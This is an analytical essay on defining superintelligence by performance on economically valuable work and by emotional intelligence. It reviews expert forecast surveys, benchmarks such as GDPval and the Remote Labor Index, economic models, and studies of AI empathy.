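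These statements place superintelligence above AGI without specifying how far above. According to the May 2023 post, which comes closest to a description, it is conceivable that within ten years AI systems will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The post uses economic output to illustrate scale, not to define superintelligence.

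Other writers have been less careful. Walker, in *Superintelligence (ASI)*, defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across "most economically valuable or intellectually demanding tasks". The entry is from the online glossary of Klu, a company Walker co-founded. It is undated but mentions an event from 2024, so he wrote or revised it that year or later. It shows how people use the word but carries no special authority, and there is no sign that Walker was the first to use the Charter's phrase this way.

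The transfer lowers the bar for superintelligence a great deal. A system that slightly outperformed people at most economically valuable work would be AGI under the Charter, but it would also seem to be a superintelligence under Walker's opening definition, leaving no distinction between the two.

Walker probably didn't intend this, because the rest of the entry makes much stronger claims than its first sentence. It quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", and adds that a superintelligence could outperform humans in "virtually all activities". It also lists learning ability, creativity, problem-solving and emotional intelligence as part of superintelligence.

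*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Marine Corps University website, confuses the terms in the opposite direction, giving AGI something like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It uses both "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in all relevant or useful domains. Readers of a forecast for either term therefore have to check which definition the forecaster used.

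### Every task and every occupation

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to its *FAQ*, the group has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

The survey has two work-based milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so a machine counts even if nobody buys it.

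| | Term defined | Range of work | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Advanced AGI | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that needs a human intelligence | Usable in place of a human |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Human-level AI | Human jobs | The share that machines can do |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
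| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Superintelligence | Most professions | Greatly surpasses every human |
| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers |

AI Impacts defines HLMI very differently from Müller and Bostrom. A machine that equalled typical practitioners in 60% of professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, even at enormous expense. AI Impacts' definition requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. That is stricter than the Charter's definition of AGI and looks more like a definition of superintelligence, although it doesn't require a wide margin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)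 nevertheless includes AI Impacts' HLMI date among its forecasts for AGI.

The AI Impacts milestones are easier to reach than Bostrom's superintelligence in one way. They refer to "machines" in the plural, so thousands of specialised machines, one for each task, would be enough, whereas Bostrom required a single intellect.

The latest edition, with answers from December 2024, appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its main results. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. The dates for every occupation in the first two rows come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

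| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks of a nurse or a judge, and so they can do those occupations. Let $T_{\text{task}}$ be the year in which machines can do every task and $T_{\text{occ}}$ the year in which they can do every occupation. Then $T_{\text{occ}}\le T_{\text{task}}$, and for any year $t$

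$$P(T_{\text{occ}}\le t)\;\ge\;P(T_{\text{task}}\le t)$$

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it is 56 years later. Deciding what to do next is also a task, which counters the objection that a job is more than a list of tasks because somebody has to do that and fit the pieces together.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 edition, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether the researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then sit unused for several generations. He adds that the result confused the survey team. According to Portfolio, the team behind the latest edition still doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may explain part of it.

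*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants got the question about tasks and others got the one about occupations, so no individual respondent has to be inconsistent. But chance differences between the two groups can't fully explain the gap, because AI Impacts found in 2023 that the two questions had "as always" produced very different answers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers the economic explanation that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability. This would explain the later date, since hospitals and courts can take decades to adopt a technology. However, it doesn't fit the definition, which only requires that such machines *could* be built. It could still be partly right if respondents took the question to be about deployment, as the phrase "full automation of labour" suggests.

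It seems more likely that the two wordings bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and may make an AI researcher think of the problems used to test AI systems. "Every occupation" may make them think of particular workers, such as a midwife, a priest or a kindergarten teacher, and look for the one whose job will be hardest to automate. Machines can't do "every" task or occupation until they can do the last one, so remembering a single hard case can add decades to a forecast. One could test this conjecture by asking respondents to list the hardest occupations before they answer the question about tasks, and seeing whether they give later dates.

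AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis, combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single distribution, which gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range describes the respondents' beliefs better than either median. But merging the answers doesn't explain why they differ, and the result depends on how much weight each question gets.

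The latest figures also have limits unrelated to wording. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after those invited by mistake were removed. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, a long time in this field.

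The median prediction for high-level machine intelligence was 2040 among Müller and Bostrom's respondents and 2042 among AI Impacts' latest respondents, twelve years later. But the first group was predicting machines that do most professions about as well as a typical person, and the second was predicting machines that beat human workers at every task and cost less. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, giving such similar dates for a harder target would be a large shift towards earlier predictions. They probably aren't comparable, since 42% of the earlier responses came from people who had attended conferences on AGI.

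## Is outperforming people at paid work a good test of superintelligence?

Paid work has an advantage over most measures of intelligence because people outside the laboratory already check it, and they can do so without first settling on a theory of intelligence. A client who commissions a floor plan checks whether the rooms have the right dimensions, and an employer who keeps paying a bookkeeper presumably finds the books in order.

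Work also draws on many abilities at once. A nurse who hands over a patient at the end of a shift has to remember what happened, judge what matters and explain it to a tired colleague. A system might pass separate tests of memory, judgement and speech and still be bad at this. It's also hard to see how one lucky trick could make a machine good at nursing, tax law and plumbing, so a single system that did well at all three would probably have general ability. (The evidence would be weaker if ten thousand specialised programs shared the work, as the AI Impacts wording allows.)

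People also care about work. If machines outperform humans at most of what employers pay for, wages, tax revenue and the bargaining power of ordinary people are all at stake, whether or not the machines are called superintelligent.

A definition based on paid work can require either that machines be able to do the work or that they have actually taken it over. National statistics show the second, but only after the fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of AGI definitions and finds that the economic ones cannot be used to classify current systems without evidence that those systems substitute for labour. Aguilera Briones scored the definitions himself, but the point is fair. If the definition requires only ability, someone has to build a test for it, rather than look up the answer in existing statistics.

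### Prices and abilities

The pay for a task depends on how many people can do it and how many want it done, as well as on how difficult it is. Clerks once earned a living by doing long calculations by hand. Those calculations are still just as hard for people, but calculators have made the skill almost worthless on the labour market.

Prices can also be far below what a service is worth to its users. Economists call the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay "consumer surplus". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year. A measure based on AI companies' revenue would not include this surplus.

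Economic value isn't a cognitive property. This is a serious objection to defining superintelligence by paid work, but less obviously an objection to using paid work as a test for it. A mercury thermometer works well because the length of the mercury column is reliably linked to temperature, even though the two are different things. Wages are harder to use this way because a very capable AI would itself change how they relate to intelligence.

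Suppose that an economy pays 100 in wages: 60 for desk work, 25 for care and 15 for manual work. An AI system outperforms everyone at desk work and is worse than people at the rest. It covers 60% of the wage bill, so it outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work. Then its owners rent it out cheaply, and the price of desk work falls by 90%. If people buy the same quantity as before, desk work is now worth 6, and the system's share is

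$$\frac{6}{6+25+15}=\frac{6}{46}\approx 13\%$$

The system can do exactly what it could do before, but it no longer meets the definition.

Cheaper desk work would probably lead people to buy more of it. If they buy $q$ times as much, the share becomes

$$\frac{6q}{6q+40}$$

At five times the old quantity this is 43%, and the system only gets back above half once people buy nearly seven times as much. That seems possible for software and unlikely for tax returns. (If people insist on human carers and pay them more as they get richer, the share falls further.)

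The standard reply is to fix a base year, much as statisticians do when they measure economic growth at constant prices. If the weights come from the year before the system arrived, desk work keeps its 60% weight, so the system's success can't disqualify it.

But someone has to choose the base year and the country. With weights from 1800, when most people worked on the land, tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines would together score very well, though nobody thinks they are intelligent. Base-year weights also leave out every kind of work invented since. Choosing a recent year reduces both problems, but they grow as that year recedes. The choice of country matters because rich and poor economies divide their wages quite differently among kinds of work. These arbitrary choices may be tolerable in a forecast or a contract, since a fixed threshold is much easier to use than one that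 moves with prices. But ease of use is no reason to equate 60% of wages in a particular year with 60% of intelligence.

People who build benchmarks disagree about the weights. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make the most of frontier models, so their test includes chip design and quantitative trading and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. The GDPx weights are useful to an investor who wants to know where AI will make money. But they follow the market for AI even more closely than wages do, so they are no better as a measure of intelligence.

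### Cheaper is not the same as better

Employers can replace workers with machines that are no better at the job. Automated phone menus took over much of the work of receptionists, though few callers would say the menus did it better. Suppose a system did every job as well as the median person in that job, for 1% of the wage. It would take over most paid work without doing any job better than the median worker.

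Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence complicates this a little, because a million cheap copies of an average engineer might together do what no engineering company can. But the evidence for that would have to be what the copies achieved together, not how little each one cost.

A lot of paid work also has a limit on how well it can be done. Once a tax return is correct and claims every deduction, a superintelligence could finish it sooner than a good accountant but couldn't improve on it. A test made of such tasks can show that a system has reached professional level, but not how far beyond that level it is. Measuring that requires tasks where much better results are possible, such as designing a drug for a disease that nobody can treat, and these make up a small part of total wages.

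Cost can also mislead in the other direction. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. If that's right, a cheaper model or a person will go on doing some work that Fable 5.2 would do better.

### Unpaid and physical work

A test based on wages counts childcare only when someone is paid for it. If two neighbours stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it instead, total wages rise, even though there are no more children to look after and neither neighbour has learned anything new.

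One could estimate what unpaid work would cost at market wages and add it to the total. In the invented economy, suppose parents and relatives do unpaid care that would cost another 40. The desk-work system then covers 60 of 140, or 43%, and no longer does "most" of the work. But if the definition leaves out manual work because it isn't cognitive, the system covers 60 of 85, or 71%.

A test based on paid work leaves out unpaid work. This is a particular problem if social skill or wisdom belongs in the definition of superintelligence, because people use much of both outside their jobs, such as when they comfort friends, settle quarrels between siblings or decide whether to marry.

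### A superintelligence that is no use to anyone else

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider an extreme case of the gap between ability and economic value. They model an economy of agents, human or artificial, who buy each other's products and their own. An agent that buys its own products does the work itself and keeps the money. The total amount of money is fixed. Each agent always divides its spending in the same proportions and cares only about its average utility per period in the very long run.

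Take two agents, A and B. A spends a fraction $p$ of its money on B's products, and B spends a fraction $q$ on A's. A gets utility $a$ from each dollar it spends on its own products and $b$ from each dollar it spends on B's. In the long run A holds the fraction $q/(p+q)$ of all the money, so its utility per period is

$$V_A=\frac{q}{p+q}\,\bigl[pb+(1-p)a\bigr]$$

If B's products are better, the bracket grows as A buys more of them. But the fraction in front shrinks, because A's money only comes back when B buys something from A. Differentiating with respect to $p$ shows that A gains from buying more only if

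$$(b-a)\,q>a$$

Since $q$ can't be more than 1, $b$ has to be more than twice $a$. (At exactly twice, A can at best break even.) A product that is merely 50% better isn't worth buying. With $a=1$, $b=1.5$ and $q=1$, A's long-run utility is 1 if it buys nothing from B and 0.75 if it buys everything from B. The same condition applies to B, and if either agent falls short of doubling, the only equilibrium is that they don't trade at all. (In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own spending.)

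The result about superintelligence concerns two powerful AI agents and two humans. Cai and colleagues assume that either AI gives any buyer more utility per dollar than either human does. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they get more for their money from each other or from themselves.
2. So any money that a human spends on an AI never comes back.
3. A human who kept buying from the AIs would end up with no money, and hence no utility.
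4. So the humans buy only from each other and themselves, and the AIs contribute nothing to them.

The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, the largest being that the AIs offer more *per dollar*, which is a claim about prices as well as ability. In ordinary trade theory, someone who is worse at everything can still sell by specialising in what they are least bad at and charging little enough. Humans can't do either here, because the utility of a dollar is fixed and each agent sells one undifferentiated product. Another assumption is that no human owns an AI or receives a share of its earnings.

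The restriction to the very long run also matters. Suppose a human can spend a dollar at home and get 1 unit of utility per period forever, or spend it on an AI and get 100 units once. Spending at home gives the higher long-run average. But if the human values each period 5% less than the one before, the home option is worth $1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots=20$ units, so spending on the AI is better. Cai and colleagues leave discounting, a growing money supply, different kinds of products and players who control several agents to future work.

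The model, then, is weak as a forecast but more useful as a counterexample. In its equilibrium, the AIs offer better value than people at everything, but they earn nothing from people and displace none of their work. A definition based on profits from human customers, or on human jobs actually replaced, would exclude them. The definition in OpenAI's Charter would include them if they offer better value because their work is better, since it doesn't require that anyone hires them. The counterexample is therefore evidence against definitions based on realised value, but not against those based on the ability to do valuable work.

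### Two benchmarks made of paid work

Two benchmarks test that ability fairly directly, and they choose their tasks in opposite ways.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built around 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total wages and kept those in which a language model classified at least 60% of the tasks as digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report on an insurance claim or a price quote for medical equipment.

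Experts in the occupation compare the system's work with a professional's, without labels, and say which is better or that they are equally good. The blinding isn't perfect. For example, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok, xAI's model, sometimes mentioned its own name. Any two graders reach the same verdict only 71% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from real jobs. Scale AI, which created it with the Center for AI Safety, says on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page that the benchmark consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos and data analysis. Three trained evaluators compare an AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the system's work as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the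 share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for 44 occupations | Real freelance projects |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Human comparator | An experienced professional in the occupation | The freelancer who did the project |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the system's work or see a tie | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good |
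| Left out | Physical work, communication between people, proprietary software | Physical work, direct contact with clients, results that take long to judge |
| Score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The last row is about the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the first figure, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the second. The highest automation rate so far is 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Progress has been fast on both benchmarks. When each benchmark launched, the best system reached 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

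A human expert would score roughly 50% on GDPval. Two equally good professionals would beat each other equally often, and because ties also count, each would score slightly above 50%. GPT-5.5 scores 84.9%, well above parity, and loses to the professional on about 15% of the tasks. However, its score includes ties, where it matches the professional rather than outperforming them. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) break down the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, into 50% wins and 21% ties.

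The kind of work involved may explain why the same model does so much worse on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that its projects mostly call for images, sound, video or 3D models, while GDPval mostly calls for research and writing, which AI models are generally better at. The models may also lack the right tools, since the test computers run Linux and can't run Photoshop, so a model has to use a less capable substitute.

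Brand and Burnham also mention that the projects take people longer. That explanation looks weaker because the Center for AI Safety has since found that success on the index does not fall as projects take people longer to complete.

The standard that evaluators apply may also matter. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator would discover this only by opening the 3D file. Brand and Burnham note that there is little public information on whether GDPval's experts judge work as paying customers would or by its appearance.

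An AI judge makes such mistakes far more often. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to match human verdicts on older models' work, then tried it on newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. If checking work takes as much skill as doing it, human experts will also be unable to judge a superintelligence's work once it is far better than their own. They might mark an unfamiliar but superior legal strategy as a mistake.

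### What the scores say about a work-based definition

GDPval is mainly relevant to the "outperform humans" part of the definition. It compares models with experienced professionals, a demanding baseline, and finds that models now beat them more often than not on self-contained desk tasks. It doesn't measure by how much, since a slightly better spreadsheet and a vastly better one both count as a win. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with stronger and stronger models once people are too easy to beat. The benchmark would still be useful for comparing models with each other, but it would no longer compare them with humans.

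GDPval is much less informative about "most economically valuable work", even though Patwardhan and colleagues chose its occupations by wages. A high score on 30 tasks from an occupation isn't the same as doing the job. The prompts contain all the necessary context, whereas real workers often have to find out what their boss wants, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse with less context. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored perfectly, people would delegate more and spend more time checking the results, but whole professions would not be lost to AI.

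The Remote Labor Index is a better test of autonomy, because a system has to carry a commissioned project from the brief to the finished files. It also provides evidence about cost. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it used the whole budget every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each accepted project would cost about $950, counting the failures. The freelancers charged an average of $633 and a median of $200. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished within the budget, so $950 is an upper limit. But the calculation shows that an automation rate alone can't establish that a system works "more cheaply" than people.

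The automation rate counts every project equally regardless of price, but half of the projects cost $200 or less, and all 240 together cost $143,991. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but would have done at most $24,000 worth of work, or 17% of the total value. Scale AI therefore also reports how much each system would have earned.

Scores for newer models are harder to interpret. OpenAI has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, but gives no absolute score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol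 on this version, although it scored six points higher on the company's general index of intelligence. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis noticed that the newer model took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for the older one. If that explains the gap, the newer model scored lower because it did less work on each task, and the score is weak evidence about its ability.

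In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) find little sign of sudden jumps in AI performance on job tasks. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks, and progress was mostly continuous and spread over many tasks at once. The tasks were all text-based and of a kind that language models can attempt, so the finding doesn't cover the audio and design work where models are most uneven. But if progress is generally this gradual, the date on which AI outperforms people at "most" work will depend heavily on where one puts the cut-off.

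### Time horizons

METR measures something different, namely how long a task an AI system can handle. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then looks at how a system's success rate changes with that time. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The probability is one half at $t=h$, so $h$ is called the system's "50% time horizon". In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably.

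This matters for the part of a work-based definition that covers long projects. METR's own description of AGI includes complex projects that last months, but 16 hours is two working days. The figure is also for a 50% success rate, and few employers would keep a worker who failed half their assignments.

The method only works if $\beta$ is positive, meaning that tasks which take people longer are harder for the system. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as tasks take people longer, so $\beta$ is about zero or negative and $h$ has no useful meaning. Current models can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore doesn't apply to paid work in general.

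### From tasks to firms

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the effects of AI so far as muted. It reports no big changes in employment or market structure, though it does report leaner start-ups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. If AI models beat professionals at most GDPval tasks, one might expect a larger effect on what companies produce.

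They offer an explanation that doesn't require the test scores to be wrong. Companies compete as teams, and benchmarks usually test one system against one person. In their example, a coder has skill 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$:

$$L=\frac{2}{1/\bar y_1+1/\bar y_2}$$

Working alone, each person has a competence of 1.8, because their weak skill limits their strong one. Together they average 5 on both skills, so their competence is 5. An AI with skill 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as either person, but less competent than the pair.

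The model also includes coordination, meaning how well workers build on each other's work. With a coordination level $c$ below 1, output per worker is highest in a firm of size

$$m^*=\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1$$

At $c=0.75$ the best firm size is 6, and at $c=0.9$ it is between 16 and 17. As $c$ approaches 1, the limit on size disappears, and one giant firm of AI agents could outproduce all the others. The numbers are illustrative, but Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of misunderstandings, lost context and poor checking. In this model, an ASI has to exceed every human at both tasks and coordination, and $c$ has to exceed 1, so being better than every individual at every task is not enough.

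Evidence from firms shows how AI is being deployed, and only indirectly what it can do. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments their rules. AI systems could therefore be very capable even if their effects on output in 2026 are small. Growing use isn't conclusive evidence of ability either. Newsroom America summarises a study in which OpenAI found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, and linked gains on benchmarks to faster growth in use. But the number of requests doesn't measure how much useful work gets done, since an employee who asks four times before getting a usable answer adds four requests to the total.

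## Does emotional intelligence belong in the definition?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out direct dealings with people, so a system could get a perfect score on both and still upset the customers it spoke to. Some accounts of superintelligence exclude such a system because they require emotional intelligence.

### What emotional intelligence is

The psychologists Peter Salovey, John Mayer and David Caruso developed the "ability model", which treats emotional intelligence as four mental skills. A manager might use these skills when she has to tell her team that the company has cancelled their project.

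- *Perceiving emotions:* she notices that one colleague has gone quiet and is gripping his pen.
- *Using emotions to help thinking:* she knows that a gloomy team will be better at checking figures than at brainstorming, and plans the afternoon accordingly.
- *Understanding emotions:* she expects disappointment to turn into anger if nobody explains the decision.
- *Managing emotions:* she keeps her own irritation out of her voice and takes the quiet colleague aside.

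Personality-based accounts also include traits such as optimism, assertiveness and self-confidence, which researchers usually measure by asking people to describe themselves. These traits seem hard to fit into a definition of superintelligence. A questionnaire item such as "I usually look on the bright side" has no correct answer, and a machine far more optimistic than any human would probably make worse decisions. The ability model fits better because a machine can do its tasks well or badly.

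Social skill is broader than emotional intelligence and includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. People can have one without much of the other. A negotiator may get excellent terms because she knows the figures better than the other side, without noticing how anyone feels. A shy person may know how everyone in the room feels but say nothing.

### From "social skills" to "emotional intelligence"

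Bostrom's 1998 definition lists social skills but doesn't mention emotions. Walker's glossary entry, written at least 26 years later, lists emotional intelligence instead of social skills.

A typology from the years between may have contributed to the change. *Siri, Siri, in my hand* (Kaplan and Haenlein, 2019), a business journal article, classifies AI in two ways. The first is by kind of intelligence. "Analytical" AI has cognitive intelligence, "human-inspired" AI adds emotional intelligence, and "humanized" AI adds social intelligence to both. The second is by stage of evolution, from narrow to general to super. Brewminate's *Runaround Isaac Asimov and Four Seasons of Artificial Intelligence from 1942*, a history of AI that uses the same typology, presents these as alternative ways to classify a system.

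The typology therefore doesn't make emotional intelligence a condition of superintelligence, and it keeps emotional and social intelligence separate. Some later writers may have lined up its scales, because each has three steps, and concluded that a superintelligence must also be "humanized". Or they may never have read Kaplan and Haenlein, and used "emotional intelligence", a familiar phrase in business since the 1990s, to mean being good with people.

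The change of wording affects which systems qualify. A machine that wins every negotiation because it has better facts has a social skill, but it may have little emotional intelligence.

### Recognising, responding and feeling

When a good nurse comforts a frightened patient, she recognises the fear, responds in a way that helps, and probably feels something herself. A definition based on performance can require the first two, because other people can check them. They can compare the nurse's reading of the patient with what the patient says later, and see whether the patient calms down.

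There is no agreed test for feeling. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, divide empathy into sharing someone's experience, taking their perspective, and being concerned for them. They assert that AI has no emotional experience, so it can't share anyone else's and has no genuine wish to relieve their suffering. Many people would agree, but a definition based on performance doesn't have to settle the matter. Bostrom's definitions explicitly leave open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so they can't also require it to feel.

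Feelings might still matter indirectly. Perhaps only a being that has grieved can find the right words for a widow. If so, a machine without feelings would give worse replies than people do, and a definition based on performance would exclude it for that reason, even if the definition didn't mention feelings.

### Scores on emotional intelligence tests

Language models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies in which psychologists first validated the tests.

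| Test | What the test-taker has to choose | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that best fit a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | What to think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What to do when someone else at work is upset | 75% | 45% |

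The models averaged 81% and the humans 56%. In a typical STEU question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the options for how Alfonso feels include joy, regret and relief.

The human scores are averages, mostly of university students, and a definition of superintelligence usually requires more than beating an average. On GEMOK-Blends, the models' mean was 18 points, or one standard deviation, above the human mean. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six did better than the average model. On GECo Regulation, the models led by 2.7 standard deviations, and fewer than one person in a hundred would have beaten the models' average.

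GECo Regulation is also the strangest test to give a machine, because it is supposed to measure how well people handle their own emotions. In one question, you have to say what you would think if your boss ignored your success on a big project and complained that you had neglected the others. Someone who gets furious at work may still know that "bosses are never fully satisfied" is the calmer thought. A model that picks this answer shows that it knows which thoughts are helpful, but it hasn't had to calm itself down and may have no emotions to calm. Schlegel and colleagues conclude only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions.

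The tests cover understanding and managing emotions, two of the four parts of the ability model. The full GECo also tests recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use that test. They cite a 2018 article reporting that automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text had already reached human accuracy. But having one program that labels faces and a separate chatbot that gives good advice is different from having a single system that notices a trembling lip and changes what it was about to say.

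Memorisation could explain part of the scores. The complete questions for STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online and may have been in the models' training data. Memorisation probably isn't the main explanation, because the models' lead was at least as large on GECo Regulation, whose questions are copyrighted and harder to find.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, 105 scenarios in total. Readers found 88% of the scenarios not very similar to any original one, so the model wasn't just paraphrasing. When 467 people took a new version and the matching original, they got 63% of the new questions right and 62% of the originals. Schlegel and colleagues judged the two sets equally difficult.

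That average combines large differences in opposite directions. People scored 93% on the new STEM, compared with 69% on a short form of the original, but 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. ChatGPT-4 wrote the new questions and also determined which answers were correct. When most people get one "wrong", the question may be hard, or the model may have been wrong about what the character feels.

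The original tests have a related problem, because their correct answers come from experts or psychological theories, and the models have presumably read a great deal of psychology. The tests were also developed in Australia and Switzerland. Advice that works with a Swiss colleague, such as telling him openly that his remark hurt, may be a mistake in a country where people avoid open disagreement.

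The tests differ from life most in that each question contains everything needed to answer it. Schlegel and colleagues note that real emotional situations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that much of the research relies on answers to single prompts. Suppose a woman says "I'm fine" three weeks after her brother's death. Her best friend may know that she says this when she isn't fine, that she hates sympathy, and that she will talk if someone takes her for a walk. No multiple-choice question can test for that knowledge, because it is about one person and takes years to collect. There is reason to doubt that language models are good at collecting it, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models may do better, but a higher score on the same five tests wouldn't show it. Finding out would require randomly assigning people a human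 or an AI confidant for a year and asking their families how they were doing.

### Human or AI comfort

Experiments on empathy come a little closer to real life, because people judge replies to someone in distress. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to personal stories. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected human writers and trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from an AI.

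People's ratings of a reply still depend on whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. For *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues ran nine studies in which they showed people AI-written replies and attributed some of them to a human. According to a summary by Hebrew University (2025), the more than 6,000 participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings when they merely suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

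These results are compatible, because an AI's reply can be rated above a person's even if labeling it as AI lowers its rating. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in a psychology journal, finds both effects in the wider literature. It also finds that people sometimes rate AI replies as more empathic but still prefer to get replies from a human.

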